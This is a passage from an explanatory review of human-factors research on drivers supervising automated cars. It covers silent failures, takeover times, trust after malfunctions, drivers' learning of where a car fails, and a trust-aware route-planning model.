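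Expectation does not fully explain the crashes. In a separate analysis of the half-hour before the swerve, Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. Slow responses to the attention reminders and staring at the centre of the road also signalled a higher risk. A camera that checks only whether the driver is facing forwards would rate a staring driver as attentive.

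The two sets of results are compatible. People can catch a silent failure when they expect one, as the drivers in Leeds did, but a substantial minority may miss it when the car has been reliable, as it had been for the Volvo drivers.

### How expectation delays braking

In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019) built a model of braking based on drivers' expectations. They tested it on 49 drivers in a moving simulator in Gothenburg. Each driver followed a van at 100 km/h, first with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for the vehicle ahead, and then with adaptive cruise control. The van braked six times in each drive. The third and sixth times it braked in the second drive, the adaptive system failed to respond and gave no warning.

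Drivers braked much later when the adaptive system failed than with ordinary cruise control. They also braked later at the first failure than at the second. When asked afterwards what had alerted them, 27 of the 49 drivers said the car had not slowed down as they expected, 12 said they had got too close to the van, and nine had not noticed any failure.

The model starts from the van's apparent size. As the car gets closer, the van's image grows, and the rate of growth divided by the size of the image is called looming. At a steady closing speed, looming is 1 divided by the time to collision. The driver accumulates evidence A that braking is necessary and brakes when it reaches 1:

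dA/dt = k × (actual looming − expected looming) − m + noise

Here k is how strongly the driver responds to unexpected looming, and m stands for all other evidence for or against braking. If the driver expects no looming, and if m and the noise are small enough to ignore, the evidence adds up to a simple rule. The driver brakes when the gap has shrunk from its original length d₀ to

d = d₀ × e^(−1/k)

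For ordinary cruise control, the researchers estimated k at 4.8, so drivers brake when the gap has shrunk by 19%. If a car is 69 metres behind a van and the van brakes at 3.5 m/s², the driver of the car brakes after 2.7 seconds, when the gap is down to 56 metres.

The researchers proposed two explanations for the delay with adaptive cruise control. One is that supervising makes drivers less alert, which lowers k to 1.6. In the same example, the driver then waits 4.3 seconds, until the gap has shrunk by 46% to 37 metres and the car is closing on the van at 54 km/h.

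The other explanation keeps k at 4.8 but assumes that drivers know how a working system would slow down. They ignore the looming they would expect with a working system and react only to looming beyond that. This matches what most drivers said had alerted them, and it predicted the average delay without estimating any new value from the failure data. But the lower-alertness model reproduced the spread of braking times better, and it scored better overall even after a statistical penalty for estimating one more value.

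The two explanations call for different remedies. Teaching drivers what the car can't do might correct a false expectation, but it won't necessarily wake someone who is drowsy from monitoring. The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations because everyone drove with the adaptive system second, when they were more practised but perhaps also more tired.

### Comparing silent and announced failures

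These experiments compared silent failures with each other or with less automated driving. In *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) gave half of their drivers a takeover request to test its effect. The US Department of Transportation helped fund the work.

Sixty-four people aged 19 to 65, with no experience of automated cars, drove a Level 2 simulator at 65 mph in a line of three vehicles, one second apart. After 5 miles, the vehicle ahead either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Each person completed four drives, with a mild and an urgent version of each event. Half of the participants received a sound and a visual signal with each event, and the other half received neither.

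The request made no statistically significant difference to takeover time or minimum time to collision. But median takeover times were longer without the request in every condition, and an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

The study also probably understates the danger of silent failures. McDonald and colleagues excluded the 11 drives that ended in a crash, and they don't say how many of these involved silent failures. The excluded drivers may include those who didn't catch the failure. The researchers call their result a "best case scenario" because they had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused. Participants had also spent only about ten minutes with the automation before the first failure, including the practice drive, which is probably too little for much complacency to develop.

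They then fitted the same kind of accumulation model to their drivers' braking. It matched the timing more closely than a model that drew reaction times at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of how fast the vehicle ahead was approaching. They estimated k at 7.7 and m at −0.3. The negative m means that evidence other than the vehicle's approach also built up towards braking. That evidence alone would make a driver brake after 3.3 seconds, even if the vehicle ahead wasn't getting any closer. Brake lights, takeover requests and the instruction to stay focused could all have contributed.

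A second part of their model describes how hard drivers braked once they had started. In urgent cases, the fitted deceleration rose from 0.4 to 7.4 m/s² at 4.25 m/s² per second, so reaching full braking took about 1.6 seconds. Takeover time does not include this delay, during which the car travels roughly 44 metres.

### Showing drivers what the car has missed

If drivers fail to act because they think the car has seen the hazard, the car could display what it has seen. Wang, Yan and colleagues, in *From Awareness to Intent*, a study presented in 2026, tested this with 48 drivers in a Level 2 simulator. A head-up display projected information onto the view of the road:

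- One version drew boxes around the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic lights that the car had detected.
- Another drew the path that the car planned to follow over the next 3 to 5 seconds.
- A third combined the two, and a fourth group of drivers saw neither.

In a silent failure, the box around a hazard was missing, the planned path ran through the hazard, or both. The car gave no other sign of the failure. The hazard was in plain view in three of the six scenarios and hidden at first in the rest, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. Half the drivers saw the scenes by day and half at night.

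The boxes improved drivers' situation awareness the most, and the planned path improved their trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving situation awareness. However, each combination of the four displays and two lighting conditions had only about six people, so differences between particular displays are uncertain.

A display that makes people trust the car more could also make them watch it less, and in the Volvo experiments only drivers with high trust crashed. To notice that a pedestrian's box is missing from the display, the driver must already have seen the pedestrian and compared the road with the display. Drivers tend to pay less of this kind of attention when the car is reliable. A planned path that runs through a pedestrian is easier to interpret, because the driver can see what the car is about to do wrong.

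The display also does not help if the car detects the obstacle, draws a box around it and then fails to brake. The box would then strengthen the driver's false belief that the car is in control.

### A Level 3 car that starts to tailgate

At Level 3, drivers don't have to watch the road, so a silent failure is harder to catch. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, simulated a Level 3 car that began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. At a random moment 2 to 4 minutes into each drive, its safety margin dropped from more than 7 seconds to 3.5. When the vehicle ahead then slowed, the car showed a written warning to brake in half of the drives and no warning in the others. Each participant had drives with and without the warning, in both light and heavy traffic.

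The study reports how the failures affected trust but not how many drivers noticed the tailgating. Drivers trusted the automation less afterwards, especially to handle complex situations. During the drives, the presence or absence of a warning affected their trust more than the traffic did. The results come from 50 of the 72 volunteers because technical problems and other irregularities made the remaining sessions unusable.

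Before the test, 90% of participants agreed at least slightly that they trusted themselves to resume control if necessary, but that confidence doesn't help a driver who doesn't realise they need to. The failure was also subtle. If the margin is read as a following gap, 3.5 seconds is longer than the 2.5 seconds that the cruise control in Gothenburg kept when working properly. Participants could recognise the fault only because the car had kept a larger margin during training.

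### Drivers on real roads

The main evidence that drivers do stay alert comes from Fridman and colleagues (2019), who studied people using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, on ordinary roads. They examined what drivers did around the moments when they took over from Autopilot, including how they coped with difficult situations, and concluded that the drivers remained vigilant. The study was more realistic than a simulator experiment because the drivers chose when to use the system and were at real risk.

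However, such a study records mainly the problems that drivers responded to. If both the car and the driver missed an obstacle that then moved out of the way, there may be no takeover to examine. Serious silent failures are also rare. If drivers missed 1% of them, researchers would need to observe about 300 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing even one miss. An imperfect system may also keep its drivers alert by making them correct it often, so good results with an early version don't guarantee good results with a more reliable one.

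Other evidence suggests that attention declines with use. In a four-week trial of a Volvo with combined steering and speed control, drivers were more likely to turn their eyes or hands to something else later in the trial than at the start. In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, the researcher Reagan warned that some drivers "may be getting lulled into a false sense of security over time". The trial staged no failures, though, so it doesn't show whether less attentive drivers would miss them.

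Simulator results also suggest that drivers supervising automation respond later than drivers in manual control. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most manual drivers responded to hazards before they became urgent. With hands-off automation, drivers made their first manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision.

Unlike the Autopilot study, crash investigations begin with failures that the driver did not catch. Mole and colleagues explain silent failures using a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the car failed to identify a truck. Pipkorn and colleagues cite three reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board, published between 2017 and 2019, in which investigators found that drivers using supervised automation had kept their hands off the wheel for long periods.

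On the test track, drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't, which suggests that a hands-on rule might not have prevented these crashes. Long hands-off periods may be a sign that a driver has come to rely on the car, rather than the cause of the crash. Investigations also can't show how often drivers catch such failures, because a failure corrected in time doesn't lead to an investigation.

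### Counting the failures that drivers catch

Researchers need to know how many silent failures occur as well as how many end in a crash. Carmakers could find silent failures by recording drives and checking what the car missed, using a second set of sensors or later, better software. For each failure, they could establish whether the driver acted, how much time was left and whether the danger passed on its own. The records should cover months of use, because drivers may take that long to come to rely on the car.

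Experiments are still necessary for the most dangerous failures, but each driver can be surprised only once. Suppose a new display or training course cut the crash rate on the Volvo track from 28% to 14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 130 drivers in each group, and each driver would first have to drive for at least half an hour without incident. Such an experiment should include the drivers who crash in its results and vary how sharply the car fails. It could also test shared steering, which led to faster reactions in the virtual-reality experiment with the motorcyclist, but only in drives of under two minutes.

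A backup system needs the same kind of test. FHWA, the US highway agency, reported on an experiment with cruise control that communicates with other vehicles. Drivers avoided more collisions when the car both braked and sounded a warning, but neither measure alone had this effect. However, a backup that uses the same cameras and software as the main system may fail to detect the same lorry. The important figure is how often both systems fail at once, which a manufacturer can measure without relying on drivers to notice.

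## What drivers learn from a controller's failures

Suppose a car's controller, the software that steers it, tends to run wide on wet bends. A driver who has noticed this can take the wheel before the next wet bend, without waiting for a takeover request or for the car to run wide again. If most drivers learn this way, letting them decide when to take over becomes safer the longer they own the car. If they learn slowly or learn the wrong lesson, they are a weak safeguard, and the car needs to detect when its controller is likely to fail.

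The case for giving drivers a fixed amount of notice depends less on their learning from the controller's failures, because they only have to recognise a request and know how to respond. A car that predicts its driver's reaction time has to allow for practice, since a driver who has answered ten requests will probably react faster than one who has answered none. Abbink's argument for shared steering relies on learning, because he expects drivers to feel through the wheel where the automation is weak.

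Answering takeover requests teaches drivers what the signal means and how to respond. A malfunction may change how much they trust the car as a whole. Repeated failures on one kind of road, or in one kind of weather, could teach them where and when to be ready to take over. Drivers need to know this to step in at the right places before a takeover request, but the evidence that they learn it is weaker than the evidence for the other two effects.

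### Practice with takeover requests

Drivers take over about a second faster the second time, according to the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 36 metres in that second. The second takeover came later in the same session or repeated the same scenario in another session, so drivers may have learned what to expect from that hazard as well as how to respond to a request. Gold, Happee and Bengler modelled takeover times from six experiments and also found that repetition mattered, but all six used the same hazard, two crashed vehicles blocking the lane.

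Drivers who could anticipate the request to take over were 0.54 seconds faster on average. In some of these experiments the requests came on a regular schedule, and in others the traffic or weather gave a hint. The average combines both kinds of warning, so it doesn't measure how much hints from the weather alone help drivers.

Practice also matters when interpreting research on takeover times. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the same people drove in more than one condition, so many of the recorded times come from drivers who had already taken over at least once that day. A car owner may get the first takeover request weeks after buying the car, without any practice. If a carmaker based its notice period on these averages, its newest drivers would have the least time to spare.

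In a 2017 simulator study, Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems compared four ways of preparing drivers for takeover requests. One group received no introduction, another received a description, a third practised a takeover, and a fourth received both the description and the practice. Each driver then faced two takeovers. Preparation helped more in the first than in the second, which suggests that unprepared drivers learned much of what they had missed by going through the first one.

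The unprepared drivers also trusted the automation most, both before and after the drive. Telling people that they will sometimes have to take over seems to make them a little more wary and better at their first takeover. A demonstration when the customer collects the car could therefore be worth the time, even if its effect fades once the driver has responded to a few real takeover requests.

### Trust after a malfunction

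A malfunction can teach drivers that the car is fallible. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) examined how long this lesson lasts by measuring trust repeatedly during simulated drives at Ulm University. In the first study, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while a Level 3 car drove them along a motorway and overtook seven times. After each manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 7. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned halfway through. It gave a visual and audible signal, indicated right, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

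A second study repeated the malfunction with 23 people. The researchers had warned 12 of them that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, explained how the car would stop, and let them practise the event. They had told the other 11 only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Another 24 people drove without a malfunction.

| Average trust (1 to 7) | Before the malfunction | Just after | At the next rating | End of the drive |
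|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| First study, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second study, no forewarning | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second study, forewarned and practised | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Trust fell by about half a point and had recovered by the next rating. By the end, drivers who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who hadn't. Part of the fall in the first study may come from the questionnaire, since participants answered seven questions just after the malfunction but only five at the ratings before and after that one. However, drivers who had no malfunction answered the same questions, and their trust fell by only 0.11.

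Forewarned drivers showed no significant fall in trust, and the warning didn't noticeably lower their trust before the drive. However, the researchers analysed each group separately and had few participants, so they can't be sure how much the groups differed. The forewarned drivers had also practised a malfunction. Everyone in the first study had practised one too, without being told the reason, and their trust still fell. That suggests the explanation was the main reason the forewarned drivers' trust didn't fall significantly, although this compares two separate experiments.

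Takeover requests also lowered trust in the first study. Trust fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points after the first request and then recovered, but after the second request it was still falling at the last rating. In the group without a malfunction, it fell from 5.72 to 5.12 and then to 5.02. Drivers may dismiss the first request as an exception but see a pattern after the second. The last rating again used the longer questionnaire. The experiment ended there, so trust might have recovered later.

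Whether it is good for drivers to regain trust quickly depends on how the car failed. Kraus et al. staged a harmless failure, in which the car detected its own fault and stopped safely. A driver who sees this has good reason to keep trusting the car. If the car had instead steered towards a lorry without warning, a driver who trusted it again after a few uneventful minutes would have forgotten how dangerously it can fail.

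A trust rating may also miss what a driver has learned. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, drivers whose cruise control failed came to understand its limits more accurately but trusted it as much as before. Both can be true because a driver can rely on cruise control behind a moving car while knowing that it may not respond to a stationary one. Drivers would need that knowledge to recognize when to brake.

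### Learning where the car fails

Drivers can prepare for a failure when they see signs of it in their surroundings. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, tested this in a simulator where some failures followed a cue on the road and others came without one. Drivers had either no display, a takeover request 6 seconds before the failure, or a continuous display of the automation's reliability.

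Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and understood the situation better when there was a cue. For these predictable failures, they also seemed to take over earlier and better with the reliability display than with the request. Both displays were better than none. The experiment supports the idea that drivers act on cues, but it compared kinds of failure and did not test whether earlier experience of them made a difference. A wet road is a useful cue only to drivers who already know, or have been told, that the car performs poorly in the wet.

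Studies of adaptive cruise control come closer to showing how owners acquire such knowledge. *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with the system. Participants took the same test six times over six months. It had 20 true-or-false questions, such as whether the system reacts to construction cones, and three traffic scenes in which they predicted what the car would do. Each week they also reported how far they had driven with the system and whether it had confused them.

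Owners' scores on the assessment improved, mainly because they learned more about the system's limits. But some of the gain may have come from the assessment itself, since a question about construction cones can prompt an owner to look up the answer. According to AutoVision News' *Practice Doesn't Equal Perfect*, owners who learned only by using the system still had misconceptions about what it could do.

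At the end, participants drove in a simulator for 40 minutes, and the drive included situations the system couldn't handle well. Their questionnaire scores did not predict how they responded. Nine owners missed this drive because of the pandemic, so at most 30 took part, and a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed. The result is still a reason not to treat a better score as proof of safer driving.

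An earlier experiment in the same research programme did find a link between drivers' understanding of the system and their reactions. In it, 80 drivers went through six simulated situations in which the researchers expected the system to fail (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2020). The hazards that cruise control did not respond to included roadworks, a slow motorcycle and a vehicle not centred in its lane (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety*). Carney and colleagues report that drivers with a poor understanding reacted later to some of these situations, or were less likely to react at all.

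The two results may be compatible. In the earlier experiment, the researchers used screening and training to create one group with a strong understanding and one with a weak understanding. Ordinary owners probably differ less in their understanding, which makes any effect on their driving harder to detect. Training can therefore affect driving even if six months of ordinary use has no effect that is detectable in a simulator.

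Drivers seem to learn faster about what they see than about what they don't. Carney and colleagues review a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 newcomers to cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. They learned fastest during the first drive, and their learning levelled off after the fifth, or about 115 miles. They were less aware of limits they hadn't encountered. Novakazi and colleagues combined driving records from 132 people with interviews of 12 and found that challenging situations helped drivers understand their system.

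There is little evidence that drivers learn to distinguish one road or kind of weather from another. The improvement among new owners appeared in a questionnaire, and the Toronto experiment varied the cues rather than the drivers' history. Drivers in the Munich cruise-control study were far more likely to switch the system off near an exit, but wanting to leave the road gives them a reason to do so even if the system has never failed there.

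Work from 2026 adds little direct evidence. In the tailgating experiment by Correa-Jullian and colleagues, whether the car gave a warning affected trust more than the amount of traffic did. Feng's idea that cars might model a driver's trust in each capability separately is still only a research proposal, and Feng recommends doing so only if it explains choices that a single measure of trust does not.

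### A worked example: wet bends and dry stretches

An invented example shows what a careful driver could learn from a few failures. The driver has gone round four wet bends under automated control, and the car failed on two of them. It has also covered 20 dry stretches without failing. If the driver begins with no idea how often the car fails, and treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior), the best estimate is

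estimated failure rate = (failures + 1) / (passes + 2)

This gives 3/6, or 50%, for wet bends and 1/22, or about 4.5%, for dry stretches. Suppose that an intervention costs 1, for the effort and the interrupted film, and an unhandled failure costs 10. The driver should intervene if

estimated failure rate × 10 > 1

so the threshold is 10%. On a wet bend, leaving the automation on has an expected cost of 5, compared with 1 for intervening. On a dry stretch, the expected cost is 0.45. The driver should therefore intervene on wet bends only.

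Four bends are enough for this decision, even though they leave the exact failure rate uncertain. Given the driver's prior, there is less than a 1% chance that the true rate on wet bends is below 10%. The decision is less certain for dry stretches, where there is an 11% chance that the true rate is above the threshold.

The calculation also depends on what the driver believed beforehand. Suppose a driver is as confident in the car as if they had already seen 98 clean passes. After the same four wet bends, with two failures, they estimate the chance of failure at only 3/104, or 2.9%, so they leave the automation on. Very high initial trust could therefore lead a driver to dismiss both failures as bad luck.

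Drivers also have to work out what caused the failures. If all 20 dry stretches were straight, the driver can't tell whether the cause is rain, bends or the combination. The formula gives a 50% failure rate for any situation the driver has never seen, so a driver who treats dry bends as a separate case should intervene there too at first, while one who groups all dry roads together would leave the automation on. Real roads also vary in lighting, lane markings and traffic, and few drivers keep count of all these.

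### Drivers who never find out that the fault is gone

Suppose the manufacturer now fixes the wet-bend fault with a software update. A driver who always intervenes on wet bends never sees the car handle one, so the driver's estimate stays at 50%. To learn that the fault is fixed, the driver would have to leave the automation on, but the 50% estimate is a reason to intervene.

After k clean passes, the estimate is 3 / (6 + k). It drops below 10% once k reaches 25. How many passes the driver needs depends on what they make of the update:

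| What the driver believes about the update | Clean passes needed |
|---|---|
| It changed nothing, so the old record still counts | 25 |
| The old record no longer applies | 9 |
| There is an even chance that it removed the fault, and otherwise the car still fails half the time | 3 |

Telling drivers what an update changed could therefore save them most of the trial and error, if the manufacturer is right. Even if the update has a 50% chance of being a complete fix, the first time the car takes the bend carries a 25% risk of failure and an expected loss of 2.5. A driver could reduce that loss by letting the car start the bend on a quiet road while holding the wheel, ready to correct it. Shared steering would make this easier, because the driver could feel the car steering correctly without giving up control.

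An update can also create a new fault on roads where the driver has learned to relax. Feng points out that if the car keeps a profile of its driver, an update can leave both the driver's habits and the profile out of date. If the profile shows that the driver always takes over on wet bends, for example, the car might prepare for a takeover that is no longer necessary.

### Failures too rare to learn from

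Experience can also make drivers too relaxed. Suppose the car fails to detect a stopped lorry on one dry stretch in 1,000, and the collision is as bad as 2,000 interventions. Leaving the automation on is then as bad, on average, as two interventions per stretch, so it would be better to intervene once. But after 200 stretches, 82% of drivers would have seen no failures, and if they judged by that record, they would conclude that the car could handle these stretches.

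The formula is more cautious and gives an estimate of 0.5% after 200 clean stretches, ten times the new threshold of 0.05%. The estimate would fall below the threshold only after 1,999 clean stretches, and few people would keep intervening for that long in a car that never seemed to need it. About 14% of drivers would see no failure in that many stretches and would then wrongly stop intervening.

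A manufacturer is much better placed than a driver to detect such faults. Recordings of 100,000 dry stretches from many cars would contain about 100 failures. If the manufacturer could recognise them, it could fix the fault, exclude those roads from the operating limits, or warn drivers who had never experienced the problem.

Drivers could also learn from staged failures. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2023) describes a four-session simulator experiment in which one group encountered only routine limits of cruise control and another also encountered rare ones. Drivers' understanding improved with experience, and ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* reports that those who had encountered rare cases understood the system better. This fits Beggiato and colleagues' finding that drivers know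 less about limits they haven't seen.

A driver who meets five failures in an afternoon of such training may come to expect failures far too often, or may learn those five and be no better prepared for any others. Trainers would need to explain how rare each failure is and which warning signs the failures share.

### A car that plans its route around trust

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, built a model in which each incident changes the driver's trust and the new level of trust affects the next takeover. The car uses the model to choose a route. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing a sequence of actions when some of what matters is hidden. At each step, it keeps track of:

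- the car's position on the map
- the incident ahead, which is a pedestrian crossing, an obstacle in the lane, an oncoming truck in the next lane, or nothing
- whether the car can handle the incident
- the driver's trust, which the car can't observe directly and has to estimate from ratings between 1 and 7

The car chooses the next road, and the driver chooses whether to take over. Trust then changes according to

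new trust = α × old trust + β + random variation

where α and β depend on the incident, on whether the car can handle it and on whether the driver took over.

The researchers assigned points to each outcome. An empty road earns 5, and the incidents score as follows:

| | Pedestrian | Obstacle | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car handles it | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The car fails | −9 | −6 | 0 |
| The driver takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

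They compared two rules for predicting takeovers. Both start from the driver's belief b that the car will handle the incident, and calculate the value of leaving the automation on:

V = b × (points if the car handles it) + (1 − b) × (points if it fails)

probability of not taking over = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

The trust-free rule fixes b for each type of incident, while the trust-based rule lets it rise and fall with trust. A fairly small change in belief can have a large effect on takeovers. When the incident involves a pedestrian, a driver who is 90% sure that the car will cope has V = 1.8 and takes over 14% of the time. At 75%, V is zero and the driver takes over 50% of the time. At 60%, the driver takes over 86% of the time.

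To fit the model, the researchers recruited 100 people online. Each watched nine simulated incidents from the driver's seat, said whether they would take over, saw what happened next and rated their trust. The trust-based rule fitted the data better than the trust-free rule, with a log-likelihood of −359.37 compared with −446.83 (closer to zero is better). If these figures cover only the 900 takeover decisions, the trust-based rule typically gave a 67% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 61% for the trust-free rule.

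This is evidence that trust and takeovers are related, but some of the improvement may come from lasting differences between people. Someone who dislikes automation will report low trust and take over often, even if no incident changes their mind. The researchers also compared the two rules on the same data they had used to fit them, so the comparison doesn't show how well either rule would predict a new driver's behavior.

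Trust tended to rise when people let the car continue and to stay the same or fall when they took over. This resembles the case of the driver on the wet bends, who keeps intervening and so never sees the car succeed. But people whose trust was already falling may have been more likely to take over, so taking over may not have caused the difference.

### Easy incidents first

With the trust-based rule, the planner chose a route on which the driver met the truck first, then an empty road, the obstacle and the pedestrian. With the trust-free rule, it chose a route with the truck and the pedestrian swapped. Sheng and colleagues tested both routes in a moving simulator with 22 people from a university, 11 on each route. The car announced each incident with a sound and a text message, and participants could take over at any time.

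Participants on the trust-based route took over less often and scored significantly more points. They also gave more positive answers about the car's safety and reliability, and generally trusted it more. Trust still fell when the car encountered the obstacle and the pedestrian, though it handled both correctly. People seem to have responded both to the car's performance and to how dangerous a situation felt.

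The higher score doesn't mean the route was safer. The simulated car never failed, and both routes had the same incidents, so a participant who never took over would have earned 11 points on either, and participants could lose points only by taking over. If the car sometimes failed to stop for pedestrians, building trust with easier incidents first could leave the driver least prepared for the most dangerous one.

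The points also understate the danger of hitting a pedestrian, which loses only three times as many points as handling one correctly earns. Under the model, it would therefore be better to leave the automation on whenever it handles more than 75% of pedestrians correctly, a standard no one would accept on a real road.

The rule's prediction for the truck conflicts with the simulator results. A truck incident is worth 0 points if the car fails and 1 if it succeeds, so V lies between 0 and 1 and the predicted chance of a takeover is at least 27%. None of the 22 participants took over for the truck. If each had a 27% chance of taking over, a result with no takeovers would occur in only about 1 in 1,000 experiments. The rule ranked the incidents correctly, but it overestimated how often people interrupt a car in a situation they consider harmless.

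The model can't show how drivers' trust changes when the car gets something wrong, because the researchers left out crashes and near-crashes for ethical reasons. It also uses a single level of trust for the whole car, so seeing the car handle a truck well can make the modelled driver more relaxed about a pedestrian. To represent a driver who has learned not to trust the car on wet bends, the model would need a separate level of trust for each kind of road.

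### What would settle the question

Researchers could randomly assign drivers to three groups. The car would fail several times on wet bends for the first group, equally often but in unrelated places for the second, and never for the third. Everyone would then approach a new wet bend. If only the first group took hold of the wheel early, and only on wet bends, its drivers would have learned where the car fails. If both groups that had seen failures became more cautious everywhere, they would have learned only to distrust the car.

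If 30% of drivers intervene early after failures in unrelated places and 60% do so after failures on wet bends, the researchers would need about 42 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could run the first tests in a simulator or on a test track with a hidden driver ready to prevent a crash. Afterwards they could fix the fault, tell only half the drivers that it has been fixed, and count how many wet bends each driver passes before leaving the automation on again.

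Carmakers could supply the evidence from real roads. For each takeover a driver starts, they would need to record the road, the weather, the software version and the failures this driver had already seen in similar conditions. They would also need to estimate what the car would have done without the takeover, for example by letting the software continue to plan its steering in the background. Without that estimate, a driver who prevents every failure would look the same in the data as one who intervenes for no reason.

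Feng recommends long-term tests in which the car's abilities change, to find out whether drivers notice and whether a car that stores information about its driver does better than one that doesn't. The tests should also last long enough to show what drivers forget. Someone who learns in March how the car handles wet bends may not need that knowledge again until October if the summer is dry.
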